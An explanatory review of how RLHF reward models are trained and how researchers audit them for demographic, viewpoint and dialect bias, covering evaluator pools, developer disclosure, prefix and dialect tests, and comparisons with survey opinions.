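# Auditing reward models and diversifying evaluators to reduce bias learned from human feedback

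## How human judgements become a reward, and where bias can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's opinions of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. This makes it fluent, but a fluent continuation of a request is often not a useful reply. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers, and use the comparisons to adjust the model. These people are the evaluators (companies also call them labelers, annotators or crowd workers), and all the evaluators who contribute to one set of feedback form the evaluator pool.

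Training a language model takes far more judgements than a pool of evaluators could supply. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers evaluators prefer, and use its scores in place of new human judgements. Training then pushes the language model toward any bias in those scores. A reward model has demographic bias if its scores serve or favour some social groups more than others when answer quality does not justify the difference, and viewpoint bias if they favour one side of a contested political or moral question. A reward-model audit is a systematic test for either bias.

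Many accounts of RLHF follow the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) divides it into three steps. First, evaluators write good answers, and the language model learns to imitate those answers. Evaluators then rank answers the model has generated, and a reward model learns from the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

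### One preference pair, from choice to reward

For example, a prompt might ask whether a city should raise its minimum wage. Answer A gives the arguments for and against, while answer B recommends the raise. An evaluator reads both and picks A. The two answers and the record of that choice form a preference pair.

The reward model takes in the prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, r. It is itself a language model, except that its last layer produces a score where the original layer produced word probabilities. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons:

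P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose early in training the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.7. The exponentials are about 3.32 and 2.01, so the predicted chance that an evaluator picks A is 3.32 / 5.33, or 62%. The training loss for the pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. The evaluator picked A, so the loss is −ln(0.62), about 0.47. If the evaluator had picked B, the loss would have been −ln(0.38), about 0.97. Each training step changes the reward model's weights to lower the loss, which here raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores move to 1.5 and 0.5, the prediction rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

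OpenAI collected these pairs by having evaluators rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Every pair within a ranking counted as a comparison, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 pairs. The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts.

One property of the formula matters a great deal for audits. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

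and only the difference between the two scores is left. Add 10 to both and nothing changes. In fact one could add a different constant for every prompt, to all the answers under that prompt, without altering a single prediction. The loss never fixes the overall level of the scores. A score of 1.5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another is therefore no evidence that the first user got the better answer. An auditor who writes the same question in two dialects, and finds lower scores for one of them, has not yet shown much; the sounder comparison is whether the difference between the same two answers changes with the dialect. If the dialect is in the answers, under one shared prompt, the scores compare directly.

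RLHF then trains the language model to give answers that earn a high average reward, minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the model it started from. The theoretical best solution multiplies the starting odds of producing A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). With even starting odds, a score difference of 1.0 and β = 0.1, the new odds are about 22,000 to 1. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but a language model that reached it would almost never write B, even though the reward model predicted that 27% of choices would go to B.

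Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It takes the same solution, the known form of the best language model for a given reward, and works backwards from a language model's own probabilities to the reward they imply. That reward is β times the logarithm of (the answer's probability under the model in training / its probability under the starting model), plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels within a pair, so developers can put the implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss and train directly on preference pairs. DPO leaves an auditor no stand-alone reward model to test, though anyone who has both models' weights can compute the implied rewards.

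### Where bias can enter

The mathematics does not account for who made each choice, which depends on how the developer recruits evaluators. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the screening in an appendix. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers favoured those who agreed with their own labels, with a soft cut-off at 75%. The team could not legally hire on demographic criteria, so it asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. Such screening probably gives more consistent data, but it also selects people who already judge much as the researchers do.

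Opening the pool to everyone can also skew it. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, collected messages and rankings from more than 13,500 volunteers in 35 languages. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The team advertised the survey on the project's Discord channel, so it may best describe the keenest volunteers. These volunteers still matter most, because a small number of heavy contributors supplied a significant share of the data. OpenAI's pool was less than a three-hundredth of the size but was close to balanced between men and women, according to OpenAI's own small survey.

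The instructions given to evaluators can also introduce bias. OpenAI told its evaluators to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. The reward model learned only the first ordering. Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and they suspected the cause was their own instruction to reward epistemic humility. If they were right, a completely different pool of evaluators given the same instructions might have produced the same fault. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, says that vague instructions can also introduce systematic bias into the feedback and from there into the model.

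Evaluators can choose only among the answers they are shown. If both answers about the minimum wage recommend raising it, an evaluator who opposes the rise can show a preference about tone or length but not about the policy. For InstructGPT, most of the answers came from OpenAI's own models after the imitation step, and over 96% of the prompt data was in English. In OpenAssistant, volunteers ranked answers that other people had written. Kilcher and colleagues thought this might partly explain why reinforcement learning gave them less uniform gains than OpenAI had reported. Their point was about performance, but it illustrates that a reward model depends on the answers being compared as well as on the people comparing them.

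Aggregation turns many evaluators' differing judgements into one training signal. Standard reward-model training has no explicit rule for this; it adds up the losses. If seven evaluators out of ten pick A and three pick B, the total loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.7, which means a score difference of ln(7/3), about 0.85. The result is the same whether the three dissenters are a random mix of evaluators or all the members of one group. Some projects do choose a rule, such as OpenAssistant, which merged conflicting rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a procedure for counting ranked votes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which examines whose culture and values the method captures, treats the selection of evaluators, their guidance and the aggregation of their feedback as separate decisions. This separation is useful because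 a developer can replace all the evaluators without changing the guidance or the aggregation.

Finally, bias can enter before a reward model is trained on any preference pairs, because associations from pretraining may shape its scores. OpenAI's reward model began as a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters that had been further trained on public question-answering and reasoning datasets. Ouyang and colleagues reported similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the version trained on evaluators' demonstrations. All three starting points descend from GPT-3, so the comparison can't show how much a reward model inherits from pretraining.

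### Three things called bias

Researchers use the one word for at least three measurable things, and a reward model can show one of them without the others.

The agreement gap is the difference between groups in how often a reward model ranks answers the way the group's members do. If a reward model ranks pairs of answers as women do 70% of the time and as men do 64% of the time, the gap is six percentage points. To measure it, an auditor needs judgements from evaluators whose group is known. The auditor should interpret the gap carefully, because no single ranking can agree with everyone in a divided group. If men split 60 to 40 on a pair, a reward model can match at most 60% of them, so part of a gap may reflect disagreement within a group more than neglect of it.

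An auditor can also look for lower scores for a group's language or views by comparing answers that match in content but differ in dialect, or that argue opposite sides of a question equally well. The dialect comparison isolates bias better, because two answers on opposite sides of the minimum wage will also differ in the quality of their evidence or prose, and someone has to decide what counts as equal.

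Finally, scores may change with the user's stated identity. To test this, the auditor keeps the question and both answers fixed and adds a line to the prompt stating the user's gender, religion or age. If answer A leads answer B by 1.0 for one user and by 0.2 for another, the stated identity has changed the size of A's lead. Whether that is a fault depends on the question, because a user's sex is highly relevant to some requests about cancer screening but irrelevant to most requests for help with a spreadsheet.

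A reward model that ignored stated identity would pass this last test. Its rankings could still match one group's judgements less closely than another's, because it would apply the same ranking to everybody. If a developer closed that gap by making scores depend on who is asking, the model would fail the identity test. A finding of bias, or of no bias, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure the auditor used.

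### What developers have disclosed about their evaluators

OpenAI was fairly open about its evaluators in its early papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which preceded InstructGPT, included a voluntary survey of 21 evaluators, who were more likely to be White and American. For InstructGPT, 19 evaluators answered a similar survey. About three quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or over; 22% (about four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues called the group "clearly not representative" of everyone the models affect.

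OpenAI checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of 40 contractors. A separate set of evaluators, who had produced no training data and had not been screened, preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original pool. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement, adds that reward models trained on some of the evaluators predicted the preferences of the others well. This is decent evidence against overfitting to individuals, but much weaker evidence about groups, because the new evaluators came from the same two vendors. The original evaluators agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI conceded in the announcement that the average evaluator's preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text disproportionately affects a minority.

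By 2025 leading companies were disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of public disclosure. Twelve concern how a company acquires its data, and three of those cover people hired to produce it: where the human-made data comes from, what instructions the workers receive, and how and where they work. Companies met 31% of the data-acquisition indicators on average. IBM met all twelve, OpenAI met one, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none. The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, but some of the fall comes from a harder test, because the team replaced over half of the indicators and made others stricter.

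Anthropic, for example, scored zero on all three indicators on human-made data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the same index, covers Claude 4, the company's flagship model in mid-2025. Anthropic confirmed that workers on outside platforms help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that it also uses internal teams and several vendors. It called further details proprietary. It had published instructions for evaluators in earlier research, but the scorers gave no credit for them because it was unclear whether they still applied.

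The indicator on working conditions covers pay, labour protections and any country that supplies at least a quarter of the workers. None of the three indicators covers age, gender, ethnicity or political views, so a company could have earned a perfect score in 2025 without publishing any of these details about its workers. OpenAI's survey included only 19 people, but it gave more information on those characteristics than a perfect score required.

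The pool of evaluators may also include ordinary users as well as paid workers. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a ChatGPT screen that asks the user to choose between two responses, and presume that these choices will train a future reward model. If so, some of the training judgements come only from users who choose to answer.

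Some judgements now come from a language model instead of a person. In this approach, called AI feedback, the model often checks answers against written principles or rules. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early case in which OpenAI used classifiers built on GPT-4 to detect whether GPT-4's outputs broke a set of human-written rules, then used the verdicts as a reward. People still write the rules in such a scheme, so the questions about who judges and on what instructions apply to the people who write the rules and the model that applies them. It is hard to tell from outside how far models have replaced human evaluators. Anthropic's disclosures show that it still used human preference selection in 2025, but the company treated the sources and purposes of its machine-generated data as proprietary, so outsiders cannot work out what share of Claude 4's preference data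 came from people.

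## The case for auditing the reward model: tests with altered identity and dialect

Outsiders rarely learn who judged the answers used to train a commercial language model, but anyone with access to its reward model can test what it learned from those judgements. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) call reward models "the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems". A finished chatbot is harder to interpret because its answers reflect other parts of its training as well as the values in the reward. Developers have also penalised it for drifting from its starting point and trained it to refuse some requests.

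A reward model also scores any text an auditor supplies, including text no chatbot would write. Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every item in each model's vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some models had about 128,000 items and others 256,000. The results were more informative than those from a similar test using the word probabilities of finished language models, which mostly produced common words such as "The" and "A". In two of the reward models, words for gay or Black people ranked near the bottom, alongside words for violent crime or broken fragments of code. The researchers suspect that harmlessness training is responsible, because words for minority groups turn up disproportionately in the unsafe answers that evaluators reject.

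Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, adds that tests of a chatbot's opinions run into refusals, invalid replies and answers that change with the format of the question. Auditing the reward model avoids the refusals, but its scores can still depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) had reward models score pairs of situations, one more pleasant than the other. A 70-billion-parameter model ranked the more pleasant one first only 42% of the time under a generic prompt, and 69% when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation.

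Elle also argues that any two reward models with the same rankings would produce the same language model. This is too strong, because the size of the gaps between scores also affects RLHF.

Auditing the reward model is practical because a developer can do it before using the model to train anything, and can fix or discard the model if the results are bad. Outside auditors mostly work with open reward models or train their own. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) had already tested two from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, when Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025, not quite accurately, that no major company or nonprofit laboratory had openly released a reward model. But only OpenAI or Anthropic can readily run the same tests on the reward models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

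### Changing one cue and keeping the rest

The usual design for these tests comes from labour economics. Researchers sent employers résumés that differed only in the name, and those with White-sounding names received more call-backs than those with Black-sounding names, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts. Similarly, a reward-model auditor changes one social cue in a text, such as a sentence stating someone's identity, a pronoun or the dialect, and checks whether the scores or rankings change.

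These tests are reliable only to the extent that the two versions match in everything but identity or dialect. Adding a four-word sentence leaves the rest of an answer unchanged, but rewriting an answer in another dialect changes nearly every line, and the rewriter may alter its meaning or make it clumsy. It also matters whether the cue is in the answer or the prompt, because scores from different prompts are not on a common scale.

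### The prefix audit

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added a short sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to the start of an answer and left the prompt unchanged. The sentence therefore describes whoever wrote the answer rather than the user.

The team trained its own reward models, several of them on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Each example in the dataset is a Reddit post asking for help and a pair of replies, and the reply with more upvotes counts as the better answer, so the evaluators are whoever votes on Reddit. For the main case study, the team trained Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta, on posts from a legal-advice forum. This reward model matched the votes on 79.05% of pairs.

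Unlike a standard reward model, this one reads both answers at once. Its input is the prompt followed by the two answers, and its score indicates how strongly the model favours the answer placed first. The team scores both orders and compares them. M(q, a₁, a₂) is 1 if the order with a₁ first scores higher, and 0 otherwise.

Auto-influence measures whether a prefix changes the ranking when the answers are otherwise identical. For prefixes p₁ and p₂, the win rate is

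w(p₁, p₂) = average over all questions q and answers a of M(q, p₁ + a, p₂ + a)

and the win-rate deviation is ω = w − 0.5. A reward model with no lean either way has a win rate of 0.5 and a deviation of zero. Auto-influence is the size of ω, which can be at most 0.5.

Cross-influence measures whether prefixes interfere with telling a good answer from a bad one. Let a₁ be the answer that evaluators preferred and a₂ the other. Then

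acc(p₁, p₂) = average over all pairs of M(q, p₁ + a₁, p₂ + a₂)

and the accuracy deviation is α = acc(p₁, p₂) − acc(no prefix, no prefix). Cross-influence is the size of α.

On the legal-advice data, an answer opening with "I am a woman." scored higher than the same answer with no prefix in 98.8% of cases. "I am a man." beat no prefix in 93.0%, and the woman prefix beat the man prefix in 90.5%. These win rates measure how consistently the scores favor one version, not how strongly, because a score gap of 0.001 counts as a win just as a gap of 5 does.

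Cross-influence is a better guide to how much the prefix matters, because it has to compete with a real difference between answers. Adding the reported changes to the baseline gives these accuracies:

| Prefix on the better answer | Prefix on the worse answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 79.1% |
| "I am a woman." | none | 88.0% |
| none | "I am a woman." | 61.1% |
| none | "I am a man." | 75.4% |
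| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 84.9% |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | 69.9% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | 79.0% |

Attaching the woman prefix to the worse answer lowered the reward model's accuracy by 18 percentage points. Attaching it to both answers barely changed accuracy, so the prefix works like a bonus added to an answer's score. The racial prefixes had a similar effect. "I am black." beat no prefix in 99.4% of cases and beat "I am white." in 79.4%. Accuracy fell by 15 points when only the worse answer carried "I am black."

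The effect also appears in models other than Llama 2. Kumar and colleagues trained reward models from seven language models on the same legal-advice data, and the average cross-influence of the gender prefixes ranged from about 4 to 14 points. For answers from a human resources forum, putting the man prefix on the better answer and the woman prefix on the worse one lowered the Llama 2 7B reward model's accuracy to 47%, slightly below chance.

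### The favoured group changes with the data

On all four Reddit forums tested, the reward models favoured the woman prefix over both the man prefix and no prefix. The order for race was less regular, but the models generally favoured Black first, then Hispanic, then white, with no prefix last. A developer who assumed the more familiar bias towards men and white people, and corrected for it, would have made these models more biased.

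The results changed when the team trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where language models wrote the answers. Using no prefix now beat using either gender prefix, and the woman prefix did at least as well as the man prefix. The racial results were noisier. Using no prefix and using "I am white." roughly tied for first, and "I am black." came last.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that a human identity looks out of place in a machine-written answer, so the reward model marks it down. If so, the reverse probably holds on Reddit, where people often say who they are before giving advice. Part of the 98.8% may then be a premium for any personal opening. The published prefixes include no neutral sentence such as "I am a tenant.", so the experiment cannot separate that premium from a preference for women. The comparison of the woman prefix with the man prefix is the more convincing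 evidence of gender bias, because both answers open with a personal statement. (The team also compared models before and after reward training and attributed most of the bias to the preference data.)

### Identity in the prompt

A more natural worry for users is that the reward changes when the prompt states who is asking. Demir, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), using a newer open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in describing a person as black or white, or as male or female, and kept the requests where the description should make no difference, such as asking for cooking instructions. A language model generated 16 answers to each prompt. The team kept the answers that contained no racial or gendered words and scored each one under both versions of its prompt.

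The same answer scored about 0.24 higher on average under the white or male version. The white version scored higher in 69% of comparisons and the male version in 74%.

Demir and colleagues train with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A constant shift between prompts would therefore have no effect on training, even though it seems like favouritism.

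However, the size of the shift depended on which prompt the answer was written for. When scored under the white prompt instead of the black one, answers that the language model had written for the white prompt gained 0.331, while those written for the black prompt gained 0.153. The average, 0.242, is the constant part of the shift, which is harmless. Half the difference, 0.089, is a bonus that an answer earns under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the bonus is about 0.146. Because this bonus raises some answers above others under the same prompt, training acts on it and encourages the language model to write differently for each group. Some of this may be sensible tailoring, since a language model labeled which requests made identity irrelevant, using rules the team had developed with experts, and may have mislabeled some.

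Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models and language models trained on preferences, and examined five in depth. In one test, they swapped "he", "she" and gender-neutral pronouns in sentences about people's occupations and compared the scores. In another, the models scored a stereotyped continuation of a sentence against one that reversed the stereotype. Leading reward models tended to score the reversed version higher for race and religion, but the stereotyped version higher for gender and profession. Averaging over all four gives a score near zero, which would look neutral.

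The two gender tests also gave conflicting results. Of the five models, the one that appeared least biased on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on the other. A high rank on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models, didn't guarantee low bias either. Across 24 models, higher benchmark scores correlated with more avoidance of racial stereotypes (a rank correlation of 0.56) but somewhat less avoidance of gender stereotypes (−0.37). One good result, even on a test of gender bias, therefore doesn't show that a reward model treats men and women alike.

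### The dialect audit

People reveal their background through how they write far more often than by stating it. Mire and colleagues tested for bias against African American Language (AAL), comparing it with White Mainstream English, their name for what is often called standard American English. AAL is a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, and it has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation.

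The team removed the examples containing computer code from RewardBench, which left 1,843. Each has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The team translated all three texts into AAL using two sets of ten rules. The first set changes grammar, turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and the second changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. Earlier researchers had asked AAL speakers to check the rules. The speakers accepted each grammar rule at least 91% of the time. They rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

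Mire and colleagues tested 12 stand-alone reward models and 5 language models trained with DPO, whose implied rewards they calculated. All 17 ranked the better answer first less often in AAL. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, with a maximum of 7, and was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. The missing common scale is not a problem here because each comparison takes place within one prompt.

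Some individual reversals were worrying. In the iPhone example, one model scored a refusal higher in White Mainstream English but the answer that gave away the PIN higher in AAL. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, another model scored a sympathetic reply higher in White Mainstream English and a flat refusal higher in AAL.

No AAL speakers judged the answers, so this is not an agreement gap. The preferences come from the original benchmark. People made some of the choices, and for others the benchmark's designers paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's and assumed the strong model's was better. Mire and colleagues assume that the better answer stays better after translation. This is reasonable if the translation only changes the dialect, but where a translation rule garbles a sentence, the reward model may be correct to score the other answer higher.

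Another test measured whether reward models favour replies in the user's own dialect. For the same prompt, it compared the scores of an AAL answer and its White Mainstream English original. All 17 models scored the White Mainstream English answer higher, both after White Mainstream English prompts (effect sizes of 0.39 to 0.96) and after AAL prompts (0.34 to 0.85). These effect sizes are Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its typical spread; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A language model trained on such scores would learn to answer AAL prompts in White Mainstream English.

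Finished language models mostly show the same tendency. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that White Mainstream English continuations were more predictable to all six language models, even after text in AAL. Results varied more when models had to choose between two continuations. After AAL text, Phi-4 chose White Mainstream English 60% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose AAL 63% of the time.

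It is debatable whether this steering harms anyone. Mire and colleagues argue that the system treats white speech as the default. They also cite a survey in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A user who writes in AAL may well want an answer in formal standard English. The accuracy drop is more clearly a fault, because hardly anyone wants the worse answer.

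### Translated text and real text

The biggest weakness of the dialect audit is that its main result did not hold on text written by people. On the machine-translated benchmark, all 17 models scored White Mainstream English higher than AAL, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. Mire and colleagues also compared scores on 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAL tweets with a human rewrite in White Mainstream English. On these pairs, six models scored White Mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAL significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The three largest effects in favor of AAL all came from DPO-trained models. Among the twelve stand-alone reward models, the average effect was close to zero.

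Unlike the translated benchmark, the tweets don't resemble chatbot answers, and they came without prompts, so the team had to leave the prompt blank. These differences could have hidden a real bias. The large effects on the translated benchmark are also less convincing than they look. Mire and colleagues ran both datasets through a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles the speech of different groups. Human-written AAL scored 0.39 for resemblance to AAL, while the better answers in the translated benchmark scored 0.10, up from 0.06 before translation. The strongest penalties therefore fell on text that only faintly resembled AAL, and human-written AAL drew no consistent penalty. This is probably because reward models give lower scores to polished chatbot prose with odd spellings and missing verbs, whatever dialect it is supposed to represent.

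One way to test whether dialect acts merely as noise would be to add meaningless errors to the same answers and compare the effects on reward scores. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, made a similar comparison using finished language models. Rewriting reasoning problems in AAL lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 points, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. This counts against the idea that dialect is merely a form of noise, but Elle did not test reward scores, so the question remains open for the models that Mire and colleagues tested.

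The same work audits ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, for dialect preferences. Elle kept the correct answer fixed, wrote the problem in both White Mainstream English and AAL, and subtracted one score from the other. Eight of the ten models gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small (no effect size above 0.25) and inconsistent. Programming problems scored higher in White Mainstream English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in AAL. Elle concludes that reward models have unstable dialect preferences.

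The design supports only weak conclusions either way, because it compares scores across different prompts, where a constant difference is harmless. A reward model could also give both versions of the problem the same average score but rank good and bad answers less reliably in AAL, which is the fault Mire and colleagues reported.

Elle's other reward test does use one shared prompt, a slightly reworded version of the "greatest thing ever" question. Words and word fragments found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those found only in the standard English texts. But the standard English list includes "Calculate" and "regardless", which are poor answers in any dialect, so the result probably reflects the subject matter of the texts as well as their dialect.

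These newer results don't confirm or overturn the 4-point drop, since Elle never measured how often the reward models ranked a better answer above a worse one. Mire and colleagues measured accuracy on examples where they had translated the prompt and both answers. They didn't measure it in the situation that matters most for training, a prompt in AAL with two answers in White Mainstream English. That combination is typical for AAL prompts because chatbots usually reply in White Mainstream English. An audit that used prompts written by AAL speakers and left the answers unchanged would be easier to defend and closer to real use.

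### What an artificial cue can show

Kumar and colleagues concede that their prefixes "do not reflect how users typically phrase inputs". A chatbot has little reason to open its legal advice with "I am a woman.", and if reinforcement learning trained it to earn the reward bonus for that sentence, it would probably make absurd statements about its gender. Testers would notice, and women asking for legal advice would not necessarily receive worse answers than men. The prefix audit shows that an irrelevant sentence can outweigh the quality of an answer in the reward model's score. To estimate harm to users, an auditor would also need to know how often real answers contain such cues and which users receive them. Kumar and colleagues point out that identity can also reach a model through earlier conversation or a stored user profile. The test by Demir and colleagues is closer to that situation,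 because the cue is in the prompt and a language model wrote the answers without any added sentence.

The choice of cue can even reverse the direction of the measured bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues sent language models 14.8 million prompts that signalled race or gender through names, dialect, earlier conversation or explicit statements. In 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, an individual cue contradicted the direction of bias shown by most cues. Dialect was among the cues that did this most often, and names rarely did. The study tested finished language models, but reward models are built from language models, and there's no obvious reason to expect their scores to be more consistent, so a test that uses the statement "I am black." may well measure something different from one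 that uses a page of AAL.

Cues given without context may also exaggerate a reward model's bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a similar audit of reward models for images, which scored matched pictures of people differently by race and gender. The differences shrank when the pictures included more context, such as a uniform or a workplace. A one-line prefix on a short answer provides almost no context.

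Finally, the format of a test can matter as much as the cue. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran gave five language models sets of applications for jobs, loans or medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first moved an applicant by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same measure, though the gap was within the margin of error. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. When the applications differed only in something irrelevant, such as a hobby, the models still described the task as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, as often as when the applicants differed by race. A reward model outputs only a number, so an auditor can't ask it what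 kind of task it detects, but can include irrelevant changes, such as a hobby in place of a race, and see how much of the effect remains.

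## Audits that compare reward scores with the opinions of groups

To find out whose judgements a reward model's scores match, some researchers compare the scores with people's answers to opinion surveys. Others count how often the chatbot answer a person prefers also gets the highest reward score. Tests that swap names, pronouns or dialects don't measure this match, only how a cue changes the scores.

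### Matching rewards to survey answers

Elle took the survey approach in *Reward Model Perspectives*, using data from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions that Pew Research had asked a large panel of Americans. Elle used 493 questions whose answers have a natural order, such as "very good" to "very bad", and compared 60 groups defined by 12 characteristics, including age, income, religion and political party.

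Elle gave each reward model a question, the list of choices and one choice as the answer, recorded the score, and repeated this for every choice. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into a distribution of opinion:

P(choice c) = exp(r(c)) / (sum of exp(r) over all the choices)

With two choices this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Elle compared the result with the share of each group that picked each choice:

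match = average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of choices. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. The match is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when all of the reward model's probability is at one end of the scale and all of the group's is at the other.

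Elle tested seven open reward models in 2024: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, Ultra and three from OpenAssistant. All are small and old by current standards, and the largest had 13 billion parameters.

How closely reward scores matched a group's opinions depended mainly on the reward model and much less on the group. On PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for one of the OpenAssistant models. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was more stable across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two models' orderings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best-matched groups included people with family incomes under $30,000, people who gave their party as "other", Southerners and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and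 people at the ideological extremes were among the worst matched.

The correlation between models was high for income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.80), and low for ethnicity (0.30) and US citizenship (0.05). The citizenship figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears, because with only two citizenship groups, any two models either agree completely (+1) or disagree completely (−1). If five of the seven models match one group better and two match the other, the average over all pairs of models is 0.05. Similarly, the figure of 0.43 for gender means that six of the seven models match the same sex better.

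### How the scale of the rewards changes the result

Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax distribution unchanged, but multiplying the scores does not. Take a question with three choices, and two groups of people. Group A splits 40/30/30 across the choices and group B splits 80/15/5. The three reward models below rank the choices identically, and their scores differ only by a multiplier:

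| Rewards for the three choices | Distribution after softmax | Match with group A | Match with group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 37% / 33% / 30% | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% / 24% / 9% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 99% / 1% / 0% | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The absolute match depends on the scale of the reward scores. In principle, Bradley-Terry training sets this scale, because each score difference corresponds to a particular share of evaluators choosing the higher-scoring answer. But the training uses pairs of chatbot answers, and the scale may not carry over to survey questions. Some developers also use other training methods or transform the scores afterwards.

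In an extreme example from Ghazaryan and Dönmez's pronoun test, the average difference in score between the female and male versions of an occupation's sentences was 0.002 for one reward model, ArmoRM, and 27 for another, Eurus-RM-7B. Softmax would give the two versions nearly equal probabilities for the smaller difference, and one version a probability near 1 for the larger. Neither model was among Elle's seven, but some of the spread from 0.73 to 0.93 could easily come from differences in the models' scales.

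Elle concedes that the absolute match is specific to each model and puts more weight on the order of the groups. But the order can also depend on how compressed the scores are. In the table, group A matches better when the scores are compressed, and group B matches better when they are not. An auditor could reduce the problem by finding the multiplier that best fits all respondents together for each reward model before comparing groups.

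Compressed scores could also explain why seven models would rank the groups alike. They push every distribution towards an even split, which is closest to the most evenly divided group. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found this pattern in language models, using 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey and 43 models. Many models favoured the answer labelled A. Averaged over different answer orders, the responses of models without instruction training were split almost evenly, whatever the question. Instruction-trained models varied more, but even GPT-4 was closer to an even split than to the American population on 19 of the 25 questions.

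They then repeated the analysis on the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA. The models appeared to best match the groups whose answers were most evenly spread, which were people with low incomes among income groups and moderates among ideological groups. Answers from people over 65 and widowed people were the least evenly spread in their categories.

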